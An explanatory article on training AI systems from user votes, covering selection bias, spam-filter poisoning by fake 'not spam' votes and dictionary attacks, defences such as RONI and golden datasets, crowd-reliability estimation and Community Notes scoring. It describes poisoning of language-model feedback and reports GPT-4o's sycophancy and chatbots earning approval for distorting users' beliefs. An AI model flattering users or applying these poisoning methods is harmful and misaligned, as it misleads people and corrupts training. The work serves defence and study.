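# Learning from user votes when some are wrong or malicious: noise, poisoning and credibility checks

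## Votes as training data and the ways they go wrong

Many AI systems learn from their users' reactions. A mail program offers a "not spam" button, a chatbot shows a thumb or a heart beside each reply, and the company stores the clicks and later trains on them. Such votes are an attractive alternative to paid annotators' judgments because they cost almost nothing, arrive in large numbers and concern the questions people really ask. But some users click by mistake, many favor flattering replies, and a few vote to teach the system something false. Statisticians, security researchers and developers of language models have studied how much a system can learn from such votes and how its operator can keep the bad ones from doing harm.

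### What an up-vote records

An up-vote records only that a user approved of an output. Often the interface has no down-vote, so a missing up-vote is ambiguous. The reply may have annoyed the user, bored them, or answered the question so well that they closed the window. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta (2025) used a heart as the up-vote and counted every reply without one as a negative example, although only about one reply in a thousand received a heart.

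A binary vote does not record the user's reason for it. Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026), in *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, point out that this limits what developers can learn about which aspect of an output influenced the rater. A thumbs-down on a wrong date also doesn't tell developers the right date. A vote supplies the correction only when there are two possible answers, as when a user clicks "not spam". Approval is also an unreliable sign that an answer is correct. Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, studied the logs of a coding assistant inside Google and warned that a user may be happy with a plausible answer that is subtly wrong, or frustrated by a correct one they do not understand.

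Most people never vote. The 372 developers in the Google study produced about 36,000 turns of conversation in nine weeks and voted on about 200 of them, or 0.6%. The low rate matters more because voters are not a fair sample of users. Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, describe the absent votes as "missing not at random", the statistical term for gaps that depend on the quantity being measured. Suppose that 800 of 1,000 replies are good, and that 1% of satisfied users vote but 5% of dissatisfied ones do. The developer sees 8 up-votes and 10 down-votes, an approval rate of 44%, even though 80% of the replies are good.

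Morandi and Viswanathan cite a deployed system with 34% approval among voters and an estimated true quality of 83%. In their own simulations, the plain average of the votes was off by 25 to 43 percentage points. A statistical correction reduced the error to between 4 and 13 points when it started from the operator's rough knowledge of how readily users respond, but without that knowledge the error was still 22 to 33 points. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) offers one reason for the imbalance, which is that satisfied users often just end the conversation. Only 1.25% of the user messages in its data contained positive feedback.

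### From vote to model

A user's vote affects a model only once someone trains the model on it. The simplest way to do this is to treat the vote as a label for a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories. For example, the operator of a spam filter stores each message with the user's verdict, and the next round of training adjusts the filter to give similar messages the same verdict.

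Language models write text instead of sorting it, so developers often train them using a reward model, which learns from feedback to predict how much people will approve of a response. The language model answers a batch of prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model because, as Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) explain in *KTO*, maximizing the score alone can worsen other qualities, such as grammar. Reward models traditionally learn from comparisons. A person picks the better of two responses, and training fits the scores so that a wider gap means a higher probability that the higher-scoring response is picked. Reward models can also learn from votes on single responses. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) note in *CleanRM* that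 products collect clicks and likes during normal use, whereas comparisons require users to weigh several responses. Any mistake in the reward model passes into the language model and affects responses that nobody voted on.

Preference tuning adjusts the language model directly, without a separate reward model, so that approved responses become more likely and rejected ones less likely. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced a version for pairs of responses. It takes the ratio of each response's probability under the current model to its probability under a frozen earlier copy, and training raises this ratio for the preferred response relative to the rejected one. KTO, developed by Ethayarajh and colleagues, needs only a yes or a no on a single response. In their experiments, it matched or beat the pairwise method on models of 1 to 30 billion parameters. A thumbs-up from an ordinary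 user can therefore serve as a training example almost unchanged, which makes votes easy for developers to use but also makes it easier for malicious users to corrupt the model's training.

### Noise, bias and poisoning

Random noise consists of votes that are wrong by accident and independently of one another, such as when a user taps the wrong button or misreads the reply. Because these mistakes go in different directions, they tend to cancel out as votes accumulate.

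Systematic bias occurs when honest votes err in the same direction, so collecting more of them only makes the error look better supported. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, using an extra reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, and the new version was noticeably sycophantic, meaning too eager to please and agree. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes this to a combination of changes, including the use of these votes, because user feedback sometimes favours more agreeable responses.

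*Who's in Charge?* (2026) found a related pattern in votes on conversations with the chatbot Claude. Conversations that could disempower the user, for instance by distorting their picture of reality or their value judgments, got a higher share of thumbs-up than average. When the harm had actually happened, approval was still above average among users whose view of reality had become distorted, but well below average among those whose value judgments or actions had been distorted. A plausible explanation is that people cannot mark a conversation down for a false belief they still hold.

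Poisoning means casting votes or supplying examples to change what the system learns. The US standards institute, NIST (2025), defines data poisoning as an attack in which the adversary controls a subset of the training data by inserting or modifying samples.

Two flip rates describe any voter, whatever their motive. A flip rate is the probability that a vote is the opposite of the correct label, and good and bad outputs have separate rates because a voter may treat them differently.

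| Correct label | Probability of an up-vote | Probability of a down-vote |
|---|---|---|
| Good output | 1 − μ | μ |
| Bad output | ν | 1 − ν |

A careful user who slips one time in ten has μ = ν = 0.1. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (Ibrahim, Traganitis and colleagues, 2024) calls this equal-rate case the one-coin model, because it treats whether the voter is right as the flip of a single biased coin. A user who is easily flattered might have a low μ and a high ν. Someone who up-votes everything has μ = 0 and ν = 1, and someone who votes by tossing a fair coin has 0.5 for both. In both cases the rates add up to 1, and the vote is worthless because an up-vote is equally likely whether the output is good or bad. A saboteur who inverts every vote has μ = ν = 1, and those votes are as informative as a perfect voter's if the developer knows whose they are.

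The developer seldom knows these rates, and different combinations can produce the same share of up-votes. If 60% of outputs are good, μ is 0.1 and ν is 0.3, the share is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 66%. If 80% are good, μ is 0.2 and ν is 0.1, the share is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.1, also 66%. Pan and colleagues add that the rates vary from item to item. Raters will mostly agree that a reply is worse if it moves a requested meeting from 10 AM to 2 PM, but they will split over whether practical advice is better than sympathy. Noisy feedback alone is generally not enough to estimate these rates, so their method relies on a small set of clean labels from experts or repeated annotation.

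### What an attacker controls

NIST lists six capabilities an attacker might have: control over training data, model parameters, inputs at the time of use, labels and source code, and the ability to query the model. A malicious voter has only a small part of this access. In the language model attack described in *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025), the attacker chooses the prompt and the vote but has no access to the training pipeline. The prompt gives the attacker some influence over the wording of the response, but the model always generates the text. Anyone who wants a false claim in the training data must therefore get the model to produce it and then approve it.

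That makes the voter weaker than the attacker in much earlier research. In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) assumed an attacker who could insert whole preference pairs into a dataset. Adding poisoned pairs equal to 1–5% of the original data was enough to make the trained model mention a chosen entity in a favourable or hostile tone. Spam filtering is the main case where the voter is not so weak, because spammers write the messages that the filter learns from.

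An attacker's most effective tactic is often to run many fake accounts (Sybil accounts, in the research literature). This raises the poison share, the fraction of the training data that the attacker supplied, and undermines the assumption operators tend to make that one hostile user has little effect among thousands of honest ones. Knowing how the system works also helps an attacker. NIST separates black-box attackers, who know little or nothing about the system, from white-box attackers, who know all of it and may also know its defences. An attacker who knows that the operator scores users on their past votes can vote honestly for a month before starting to lie.

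### Seven honest voters and three colluders

The oldest protection is to ask several people and take the majority. Suppose seven honest users vote on whether an answer is correct, each is right 70% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The chance that exactly *k* of them are right is C(7, *k*) × 0.7<sup>*k*</sup> × 0.3<sup>7 − *k*</sup>, where C(7, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* people out of seven. Suppose three colluding voters, possibly one person with three accounts, also vote and always choose the wrong side.

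| Honest voters who are right | Probability | Result with seven voters | Result with three colluders added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1 × 0.7⁷ = 0.082 | correct, 7–0 | correct, 7–3 |
| 6 | 7 × 0.7⁶ × 0.3 = 0.247 | correct, 6–1 | correct, 6–4 |
| 5 | 21 × 0.7⁵ × 0.3² = 0.318 | correct, 5–2 | tie, 5–5 |
| 4 | 35 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3³ = 0.227 | correct, 4–3 | wrong, 4–6 |
| 3 or fewer | the remaining 0.126 | wrong | wrong |

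Seven honest voters reach a correct majority with probability 0.082 + 0.247 + 0.318 + 0.227 = 0.874, or about 87%. With the colluders present, only the top two rows give a correct majority, so the probability falls to 0.082 + 0.247 = 0.329, or about 33%. The vote ties about 32% of the time, and the wrong side wins the remaining 35%.

Careless voters do far less damage. If the three newcomers toss coins instead of colluding, the ten voters reach a correct majority about 73% of the time and tie 16% of the time. If the newcomers are as honest and accurate as the first seven, the ten reach a correct majority 85% of the time, slightly below the 87% for the first seven alone, because an even number of voters can tie.

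Adding voters does not help when the poison share is 30%. Ibrahim and colleagues report that under the standard assumptions, which include independence, the error of a majority vote falls exponentially as voters are added. But seven honest voters cast on average 4.9 correct votes out of ten, just under half, so adding voters in the same proportions makes the correct side more likely to lose. With 700 honest voters and 300 colluders, it wins only about 19% of the time. The break-even poison share is about 29% when honest voters are right 70% of the time, and about 9% when they are right only 55% of the time.

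Votes can be systematically biased even when no one colludes. If a flattering falsehood fools 70% of honest users, a majority vote of seven independent honest users is correct about 13% of the time, compared with 30% for a single user.

Developers have tried to improve on simply counting votes. One approach is to require stronger agreement among voters, which helps while they are mostly honest and make mistakes independently. Another is to use each voter's record. Per-user filtering keeps or drops feedback based on everything a user has done, and gentler methods give reliable voters more weight. Ibrahim and colleagues report that on Bluebird, a set of 108 items labelled by 39 paid online workers, majority voting got 21% of the labels wrong, while a method that estimated each worker's reliability got 12% wrong. Such methods still need an assumption that doesn't come from the votes, typically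 that voters do better than chance, because the votes alone may fit the reversed answers equally well.

A developer can also keep the votes as they are and change the training loss, the measure of error that training reduces, to allow for flips. Pan and colleagues prove that their corrected loss gives the right result on average if the flip rates μ and ν are known and add up to less than 1. The pooled votes of the ten voters above fail the second condition because they are right 49% of the time, so both rates are 0.51 and add up to 1.02.

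The remaining defence is to compare votes with a trusted reference, meaning information that the voters did not supply and cannot alter, such as known answers, a reliable rater or a curated database. A credibility check is such a comparison made before training to decide whether to learn from a vote. It can cause false rejection, where an honest and correct vote is discarded. This is most likely when the user knows something that the reference does not contain.

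## Spam filters and the "not spam" button

Email providers train their filters on users' votes, and spammers can vote too. They can open free accounts, send spam to them, and press "not spam" when the filter catches a message. Providers have dealt with such votes since at least 2010.

### How Gmail used the clicks

In *The War Against Spam* (2007), Google engineers Taylor, Fingal and Aberdeen described how Gmail used its "Report Spam" and "Not Spam" buttons. Gmail counted the spam and the good mail from each source, such as a sending computer's network address or a domain name, and turned the counts into a reputation score. Both the automatic classifier and users' clicks contributed to these counts. Messages from a source with a very low reputation went straight to spam. Google also used the clicks as training labels for a system that worked out new filtering rules. A false "not spam" click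 could therefore help a spammer's later messages as well as the one marked.

Many honest users seldom or never pressed the buttons, and those who did were correcting the filter's mistakes, so Google had to guess which of the remaining messages the filter had sorted correctly. Suppose 10,000 people receive a new kind of spam and 3,000 report it. An engineer who trained the filter on the other 7,000 copies as good mail would teach it to let that spam through. Taylor and colleagues considered the problem worse for good mail wrongly filed as spam, because many users hardly ever look in the spam folder. With so few honest "not spam" votes, a spammer needs fewer false ones to outnumber them.

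### Spammers who vote

Spammers were already creating accounts by the thousand in 2007. They got past the puzzles meant to keep programs out by paying people to solve them or tricking people into doing so. In June 2010 Microsoft sued Boris Mizhen and others over spam sent to its Hotmail service. *Using All the Tools at Our Disposal to Stop Spam Scams* (Scarrow, 2010) summarized the complaint, which alleged that the defendants had opened millions of Hotmail accounts and hired people to mark spam as legitimate by hand. Virus Bulletin (2010) reported that an associate of Mizhen's had defended the messages by saying that many users had moved them out of their junk folders. If Microsoft's allegation was right, the false votes also let the senders argue that people wanted their mail.

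Other spammers hijacked real people's accounts. Ramachandran, Dasgupta and colleagues (2011), in *Spam or ham?*, studied four months of votes at a large webmail provider and found bots voting "not spam" from hijacked accounts, which let the spammers' computers keep sending for longer. Their method, which clusters accounts, was nearly ten times as effective as existing clustering methods, which were designed to catch accounts that send spam. It flagged 1.1 million accounts as potentially compromised, with a false positive rate of 0.17%. If that rate applies to all honest accounts, a provider with 100 million of them would still wrongly flag 170,000. Hijacked accounts are also a problem for per-user filtering because the real owner may have built up a good voting record.

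The best-known Gmail incidents came later. Bursztein (2018), in *Attacks against machine learning*, wrote that some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly tried to throw the Gmail filter off by reporting "massive amounts" of spam as not spam, with at least four large attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018. Bursztein doesn't say how many votes or accounts were involved, or whether any of the attempts affected the filter.

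Bursztein recommends three defences against this kind of attack:

- Limit how much of the training data any small group of users or network addresses can supply, either by capping each user's contributions or by giving less weight to each further report.
- Compare the newly trained filter with the previous one before relying on it, for instance by running both on the same mail.
- Keep a "golden dataset" of known attacks and normal messages, and launch a new filter only if it classifies them accurately.

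The first defence works against a few very active accounts. If each report from a user counts half as much as the one before, even 1,000 reports from one account add up to less than two full votes. But 10,000 fake accounts with one report each still have 10,000 full votes. Bursztein notes that limits on accounts and addresses have encouraged a black market in both, so a cap mainly raises the attacker's costs. The other two defences test what the votes did to the filter, so they don't depend on telling real accounts from fake ones.

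Gmail also combined several classifiers with a reputation system, so a spammer who skewed one component still had to get past the others. In 2019 Google reported blocking 100 million more spam messages with TensorFlow, its machine learning software. Word to the Wise's *Gmail, machine learning, filters* (2019) discusses the announcement.

False reports can also harm legitimate senders. Bursztein calls this feedback weaponization and gives the example of 4chan users who left thousands of one-star ratings to bring down the rating of CNN's app in 2017. He advises against penalizing anyone based on feedback alone. He also warns against assuming that whoever benefits from fake votes paid for them, since attackers sometimes promote innocent people's content to disguise their own activity.

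### Damaging a filter with correct labels

A spammer can also corrupt a filter without casting any false votes. *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, 2008) demonstrated this on SpamBayes, an open-source filter with over 700,000 downloads.

SpamBayes learns a score for each word. If *a* is the share of spam messages containing the word and *b* is the share of good messages containing it, the raw score is *a* / (*a* + *b*), so 0 points to good mail and 1 to spam. The filter then pulls the score towards a neutral value, more strongly the less often it has seen the word. To judge a new message, it takes the words with the most extreme scores, up to 150 of them, and uses a standard statistical test to combine their scores into a message score between 0 and 1. By default, a message scoring up to 0.15 is classed as good, one above 0.9 as spam,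 and anything in between as "unsure".

The attacker sends spam full of everyday words, and the recipient's system correctly labels it as spam. When the filter is next retrained, it counts each of those words as stronger evidence of spam and starts to reject good mail that contains them. The attacker may hope that users will stop using the filter and see the advertisements, or may want to keep a rival's bid from reaching a customer.

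Rare words are the easiest to corrupt. The table shows two invented words in a training set of 5,000 good and 5,000 spam messages, before and after an attacker adds 101 messages that contain both. The scores are pulled towards a neutral value of 0.5, here with the weight of one message.

| Word | Good messages with it | Spam messages with it | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 200 | 10 | 0.05 | 0.35 |
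| Rare | 10 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.90 |

Nelson and colleagues ran this "dictionary attack" on a training set of 10,000 real messages, half of them spam. When each attack message contained the 90,000 most frequent words from Usenet, a network of online discussion groups, a poison share of 1% made the filter misclassify 36% of good mail. An English dictionary of 98,568 words did less damage because it lacked slang and common misspellings. But the 1% is a share of messages, and the attack messages were very long. At a poison share of 2%, the Usenet-based attack messages contained 6.4 times as many words as the whole original training set.

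A "focused attack" needs far fewer words because it aims to block one particular message. The attacker guesses which words the message will contain, such as the names of a competitor's products and staff, and sends spam containing them. In a test with 300 attack messages and an inbox of 5,000, guessing 30% of each target's words changed how the filter classified 60% of the targets.

These experiments only caused good mail to be lost. The same researchers later tested an attack closer to a false "not spam" vote, in which the attacker's messages entered training labeled "good". The messages had harmless text but the technical headers of the attacker's spam. When the attacker controlled 1% of the training set, SpamBayes failed to recognize more than 80% of the attacker's later spam, compared with about 10% before the attack.

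### Reject on negative impact

Since the labels in a dictionary attack are correct, looking for false votes would not uncover it. Nelson and colleagues instead measured what each message did to the filter. Their defence, called "reject on negative impact" or RONI, works as follows:

1. Draw 20 messages at random from the existing training mail to train on, and another 50 with known labels to test on.
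2. Train one filter on the 20 messages and a second on the same 20 plus the candidate message.
3. Count how many more of the 50 test messages the second filter gets wrong.
4. Repeat with five random draws, average the results, and discard the candidate if it does significant harm.

The training sets are small so that one message can make a visible difference. The 50 test messages are the trusted reference, on the assumption that no attacker has tampered with them.

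In a first trial, the researchers tested 120 ordinary spam messages and 15 examples of each of seven kinds of dictionary attack. Each attack message reduced the number of correctly classified good messages by at least 6.8 on average, while no ordinary spam message reduced it by more than 4.4. A cut-off between these values caught every attack message and rejected no ordinary spam.

A larger trial by the same group again caught every dictionary message, but RONI also discarded 2.8% of good messages and 3.1% of ordinary spam. When the researchers trained a filter on the remaining messages, the share of good mail it classified correctly fell by two or three percentage points to 95%, while the share of spam it caught rose from 80% to 87%. Some ordinary, correctly labelled messages had evidently been confusing the filter. The researchers also warned that RONI might slow learning, because a new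 type of spam may look so unlike earlier spam that the test rejects it even when a user has labelled it correctly.

Nelson and colleagues also tried resetting the filter's cut-offs after an attack, on the theory that the attack raises the scores of both good mail and spam. This stopped the filter from marking good mail as spam, but it marked almost all real spam as "unsure", even when only 1% of the training mail was poisoned.

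RONI is slow because it trains several extra filters for every candidate message. In the larger trial, which the researchers had not optimized for speed, it made training about a hundred times slower. SpamBayes at least trains quickly, since it mostly counts words. *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* (2018) considered RONI for a neural network that classified images, but did not attempt it because it would have required training more than 50,000 classifiers for each level of harm tested.

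### Attacks that RONI misses

RONI can detect harm only if that harm shows up in the test messages. A sample of 50 messages is enough to reveal a dictionary attack, which affects almost all mail, but it may contain nothing like the one future message that a focused attack targets. In the first trial, RONI could not tell focused attack messages from ordinary ones. In the larger trial, it caught 7% of them when the attacker had guessed a tenth of the target's words and 25% when the attacker knew them all, and most of the attacks still succeeded.

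RONI also tests messages one at a time, so an attacker can avoid it by spreading the harm over many messages. *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* describes an attack of this kind, StingRay, which was used against a detector of malicious Android apps, among other systems. The attacker took harmless apps and gave each a few features of the malicious app that the detector was meant to miss. The attack succeeded in half of the attempts, using an average of 77 such apps, and barely changed the detector's overall accuracy. RONI often ran out of time, and on the 97 successful attacks where it finished, it detected none of the poisoned apps. Even a version that measured each app's effect on the attacker's target undid only 15% of these attacks.

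One false "not spam" vote among millions also changes almost nothing, so testing each vote separately would probably pass them all. Bursztein's golden dataset avoids this problem because it is used to test the filter after it has learned from all the votes, and it requires only one trained filter. But a failed test doesn't show which votes to remove, and the test can miss an attack on a few particular messages.

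Later researchers looked for ways around these limits. *Measuring the Effect of Training Data on Deep Learning Predictions* (2022) criticizes RONI for needing too many samples, and instead estimates the effect of each data source by including it in some randomly chosen training sets and leaving it out of others. A source can contain many examples, so a provider could in principle test all the votes from a group of accounts together. *A Mixture Model Based Defense for Data Poisoning Attacks* (2018) proposes a filter that models spam as a mixture of several groups, each with its own word statistics. Filters like SpamBayes are vulnerable partly because they keep a single set of word statistics for all spam, which every attack message distorts.

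RONI also needs clean mail to test against. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (2018) points out that a defender with plenty of trusted data could train on that alone. Whether a small trusted set can stop attackers without also rejecting honest examples that look unfamiliar was still an open question in 2018. A large mail provider still has a practical reason to use the votes, because spam changes quickly. Taylor and colleagues noted that the content and source of a determined campaign can change every hour, and a hand-checked collection of mail would soon be out of date.

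## Community Notes and other ratings without an answer key

A mail provider can check its filter against messages whose labels it knows. But when people rate comments, fact-checks or a chatbot's advice, the operator often has only the ratings and must use them to judge both the items and the raters. Agreement among raters can reveal a good deal about who is reliable, but not everything.

### Estimating answers and reliability together

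In 1979 the statisticians Dawid and Skene published a method for combining several people's judgments when nobody knows the right answers. An operator who knew the answers could easily measure each rater's accuracy, and one who knew each rater's accuracy could easily weigh the votes. The method estimates the two in turn. For up-votes and down-votes, it works like this:

1. Take the majority vote on each item as a provisional answer.
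2. Compare each rater's votes with the provisional answers to estimate that rater's two flip rates, μ and ν.
3. Recalculate the probability that each item is good, giving more weight to raters with low flip rates.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates stop changing.

A vote from someone who is right 90% of the time shifts the odds by a factor of 9, while a vote from someone who is right 60% of the time shifts them by a factor of 1.5. Five of the 60% raters voting the same way shift the odds by 1.5⁵, or about 7.6, so a single 90% rater outweighs all five.

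Agreement can reveal accuracy because good raters agree with one another more often than poor ones do. Suppose A is right 90% of the time, B 80% and C 70%, with independent mistakes. A and B then agree on 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% of items, A and C on 66%, and B and C on 62%. An operator who sees only these three agreement rates can narrow A's accuracy to two possible values. Let *a* be twice A's accuracy minus 1, and define *b* and *c* in the same way. Doubling an agreement rate and subtracting 1 gives the product of the two raters' values, so *ab* = 0.48, *ac* = 0.32 and *bc* = 0.24. Then *a*² = (*ab*)(*ac*)/(*bc*) = 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64, so *a* is either 0.8 or −0.8, which means A is right either 90% or 10% of the time.

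### The inverted solution

We can't tell from the votes alone whether the raters are mostly right or mostly wrong. Suppose A and B up-vote a reply and C down-votes it. If the reply is good and the raters' accuracies are 90%, 80% and 70%, the probability of these votes is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.216. If the reply is bad and the accuracies are 10%, 20% and 30%, A and B are wrong with probabilities 0.9 and 0.8 and C is right with probability 0.3, which again gives 0.216. Flipping every true label and replacing each accuracy p with 1 − p leaves the probability of the votes unchanged for any number of items and raters, so collecting more votes doesn't help.

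Wullschleger, Zarharan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models*, describe this symmetry in models borrowed from educational testing, which also allow some items to be harder than others. They start the calculation from the majority vote so that it settles on the version in which most raters are right. They argue that it would probably settle on the inverted version only if more than half of the labels were wrong, and that such data would be useless anyway.

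That assumption is reasonable for paid annotators but riskier for an open voting system, where one person may run many accounts and honest users may share a misconception. Wullschleger and colleagues tested the methods on Dopanim, a collection of photographs of look-alike animals labelled by 20 laypeople, after replacing all the labels of up to half the annotators with random ones. As the number of bad annotators rose, the methods that estimate reliability increased their lead over the majority vote. The Dawid–Skene method generally did better than the testing models when there were few bad annotators, and worse when there were many. But random answers are an easy case because they don't agree with one another, whereas the answers of colluders would.

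### One rater who can be trusted

The inversion argument explains a result in Ghosh, Kale and McAfee (2011), *Who Moderates the Moderators?*, which studies thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes on possibly abusive comments. If the operator knows nothing about the raters, no method can do better than guessing. But an operator who can identify one rater who is right more than half the time can do better, even without knowing how accurate that rater is and even if the rater skips some items.

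For each pair of items, their algorithm counts how many raters gave both the same vote and how many gave them opposite votes. On average, same votes outnumber opposite votes when the two items are of equal quality, and the reverse is true when one is good and the other bad. The algorithm finds the division of items into two groups that best fits these counts. It does this by computing the main eigenvector of the table of counts. It then labels as "good" whichever group makes the trusted rater right more often than wrong.

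The theorem assumes that each rater has a fixed accuracy and makes independent mistakes. It measures a rater's competence as (2 × accuracy − 1)², which is 0 for someone who tosses a coin and 1 for someone who is always right or always wrong. With *n* raters, *T* items and average competence *κ*, the share of misjudged items is, with probability at least 1 − *η*, no more than

6 √(log *n* · log(4/*η*) / (*cκn*)) + 2 / (*κT*),

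where *c* is a constant whose value the proof does not give. Both terms shrink as raters and items are added. There must also be enough items for the trusted rater to stand out from chance. For 95% confidence, the condition in the proof comes to about 880 items if this person is right 60% of the time, and about 220 if they are right 70% of the time.

In simulations, the algorithm needed less data than the bound suggests. With 100 raters who each voted on about 150 of 1,000 items, errors fell to a few percent even when average competence was low. With 1,000 raters and 5,000 items, errors fell to almost zero at an average competence of 0.3, which corresponds to raters who are right about 77% of the time.

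Ghosh and colleagues also considered raters who try to do harm. A malicious rater who votes independently and with a fixed accuracy does the most damage by voting at random, because the algorithm can learn to reverse votes that are usually wrong. Colluders are more dangerous. If *b* of them coordinate their votes, the bound on the error rises by 6*b*/(*κn*), where *κ* and *n* now refer to the honest raters only. With 1,000 honest raters who are right 70% of the time, ten colluders add 37.5 percentage points to the bound. The actual damage may be much smaller, but the bound soon becomes too loose to be useful as more colluders join.

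The trusted rater also solves only part of the problem, because this person's votes only decide between a complete set of answers and its exact opposite. They cannot correct a set that is mostly right but wrong about, say, flattering falsehoods that fooled most honest users.

### When most raters may be hostile

An operator willing to judge some items can tolerate far more hostile raters. Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar (2016), in *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents*, assume that only a fraction *α* of the raters is reliable, which may be well below one half. The others may collude and know exactly how the reliable raters behave. Reliable raters must make independent errors and roughly agree with the operator about which items are better, although some may be harsher than others.

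If the operator supplied no judgments, attackers could imitate the honest raters perfectly by copying their pattern of votes but shuffling the items, so that a different set came out on top. When honest raters are a minority, the operator cannot tell from the votes alone which group is honest, but can find out by rating a few items personally. Reliable raters form a large cluster with similar opinions. If they make up a fraction *α* of all raters, at most 1/*α* separate clusters of that size can exist. If a fifth of the raters are reliable, for example, the operator has at most five clusters to compare with those ratings.

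In practice, two raters rarely rate any of the same items, so the method reconstructs the missing ratings before it looks for the group that agrees best with the operator. It also allows every rater the same number of top choices, so a spammer cannot gain influence by giving half of all items the highest mark.

The goal is to select a fraction *β* of the items whose average quality is at most *ε* below that of the true best set. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the operator must judge 1/(*βε*²) items and each rater must rate 1/(*βα*³*ε*⁴). If there are as many items as raters, neither number grows with the size of the crowd. If *β* is 0.2, *α* is 0.3 and *ε* is 0.1, the operator must judge a manageable 500 items, but each rater must rate about 1.9 million, which is impractical. Steinhardt and colleagues say the number of ratings per rater could probably be reduced. The theorem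 is therefore best read as proof that a small amount of trusted judgment can in principle overcome a hostile majority.

The theorem also requires the operator to assign items to raters at random. On most websites users choose what to vote on, so an attacker can have all their accounts vote on the same item.

Without trusted judgments, an operator can assume that most raters are honest. Kleindessner and Awasthi (2018), in *Crowdsourcing with Arbitrary Adversaries*, allow almost half of the raters to behave arbitrarily, including by colluding perfectly. The rest must make independent mistakes at a rate that is the same for every item. With enough items, their algorithm recovers the raters' error rates, and it withstands far more collusion than a simple majority vote. However, an operator can't tell from a rater's error rate which items the rater lied about.

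Jagabathula, Subramanian and Venkataraman (2014), in *Reputation-based Worker Filtering in Crowdsourcing*, penalize raters for disagreement. On each disputed item, a rater's penalty is 1 divided by the number of people who voted the same way. If nine people vote up and one votes down, the nine receive 1/9 each and the dissenter receives 1. The operator averages each rater's penalties over all their items and discards the raters with the highest averages. This can catch people who follow a fixed strategy, such as approving everything, but it punishes an expert who notices what others miss. If fake accounts outnumber honest voters on an item, the honest voters get the larger penalty.

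### Limits on fake accounts

Fake accounts threaten all these methods because their guarantees depend on the proportion of honest raters. In Steinhardt and colleagues' theorem, an attacker who cuts the honest share from 50% to 10% multiplies the number of ratings required from each honest person by 125. Ghosh and colleagues say only that their algorithm can tolerate a small constant fraction of fake accounts.

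In 2007, Resnick and Sami proposed a different approach, the influence limiter, which gives new accounts almost no influence. They designed it for systems that predict whether a particular person will like an item. Each rater has a reputation that limits how far their vote can move the prediction. When the person later rates the item, raters who moved the prediction closer to that rating gain reputation, and those who moved it away lose some.

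A new account starts with a tiny reputation, and a group of accounts can do no more total harm than the sum of their starting reputations. If each starts at 0.001, an attacker with 1,000 accounts can add at most 1 to the total prediction error over the life of the system. Voting honestly for a while and then lying does not get around this limit, because the attacker must first improve the predictions by about as much as they later worsen them.

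The drawback is that the system ignores much of what honest newcomers know. The influence limiter also needs a trusted reference, which is the verdict of the person receiving the recommendations. A system that judges whether a claim is misleading has no such reference. Operators can instead use questions with known answers, or check users' votes against a trained model's predictions, but both methods bring back outside information.

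### How Community Notes scores a note

Community Notes is the fact-checking program of the social network X, which launched it in 2021 as Birdwatch. Users write short notes adding context to posts that may be misleading, and other users rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. Meta, TikTok and Google have since adopted similar systems. X publishes the code and the ratings, so outsiders can study the method and attacks on it.

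At first, a majority of ratings decided whether a note was helpful. The company replaced this rule in March 2022 with a "bridging" algorithm, which requires support from people with different points of view (Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026, *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation*). The change targeted systematic bias. Political supporters may rate honestly and still favor notes that embarrass the other side, and under a majority vote the side with more raters prevails.

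Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming Consensus*, a paper written partly by X's own Community Notes team, set out the formula. The ratings count as 1, 0.5 and 0, and the algorithm predicts each one as

predicted rating = *μ* + *i*<sub>u</sub> + *i*<sub>n</sub> + *f*<sub>u</sub> × *f*<sub>n</sub>.

Here *μ* is the average rating across the whole system (not a flip rate), and *i*<sub>u</sub> is how generously the user rates. The user's viewpoint *f*<sub>u</sub> and the note's viewpoint *f*<sub>n</sub> are numbers on the same scale. When they have the same sign, the user tends to like the note because of its viewpoint. The term *i*<sub>n</sub> is the note's helpfulness after allowing for all of this. X normally publishes a note only if *i*<sub>n</sub> exceeds about 0.40.

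The algorithm uses only the ratings, with no information about users' politics. It searches for the values whose predictions best fit those ratings, with a penalty on large values. Film recommendation services popularized this technique, which is called matrix factorization.

This example shows why a large one-sided majority is not enough. Two notes each have 1,000 ratings, 900 from a camp with viewpoint −0.5 and 100 from a camp with viewpoint +0.5. The system average is 0.5, all users are equally generous, and the calculation leaves out the penalty.

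| | Average from the large camp | Average from the small camp | Average of all ratings | Note's viewpoint *f*<sub>n</sub> | Note's helpfulness *i*<sub>n</sub> |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partisan note | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.92 | −0.80 | 0.10 |
| Bridging note | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0 | 0.42 |

A majority vote would treat the two notes the same. The Community Notes algorithm attributes most of the partisan note's support to its viewpoint, so only the other note passes.

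If only the large camp has voted and everyone in it likes the note, the ratings fit equally well whether the note is excellent or merely partisan, so the result depends on the penalty. If the penalty is five times as heavy on helpfulness as on viewpoint, the exact fit with the smallest total penalty gives a helpfulness of about 0.22, and the note still needs ratings from the other side.

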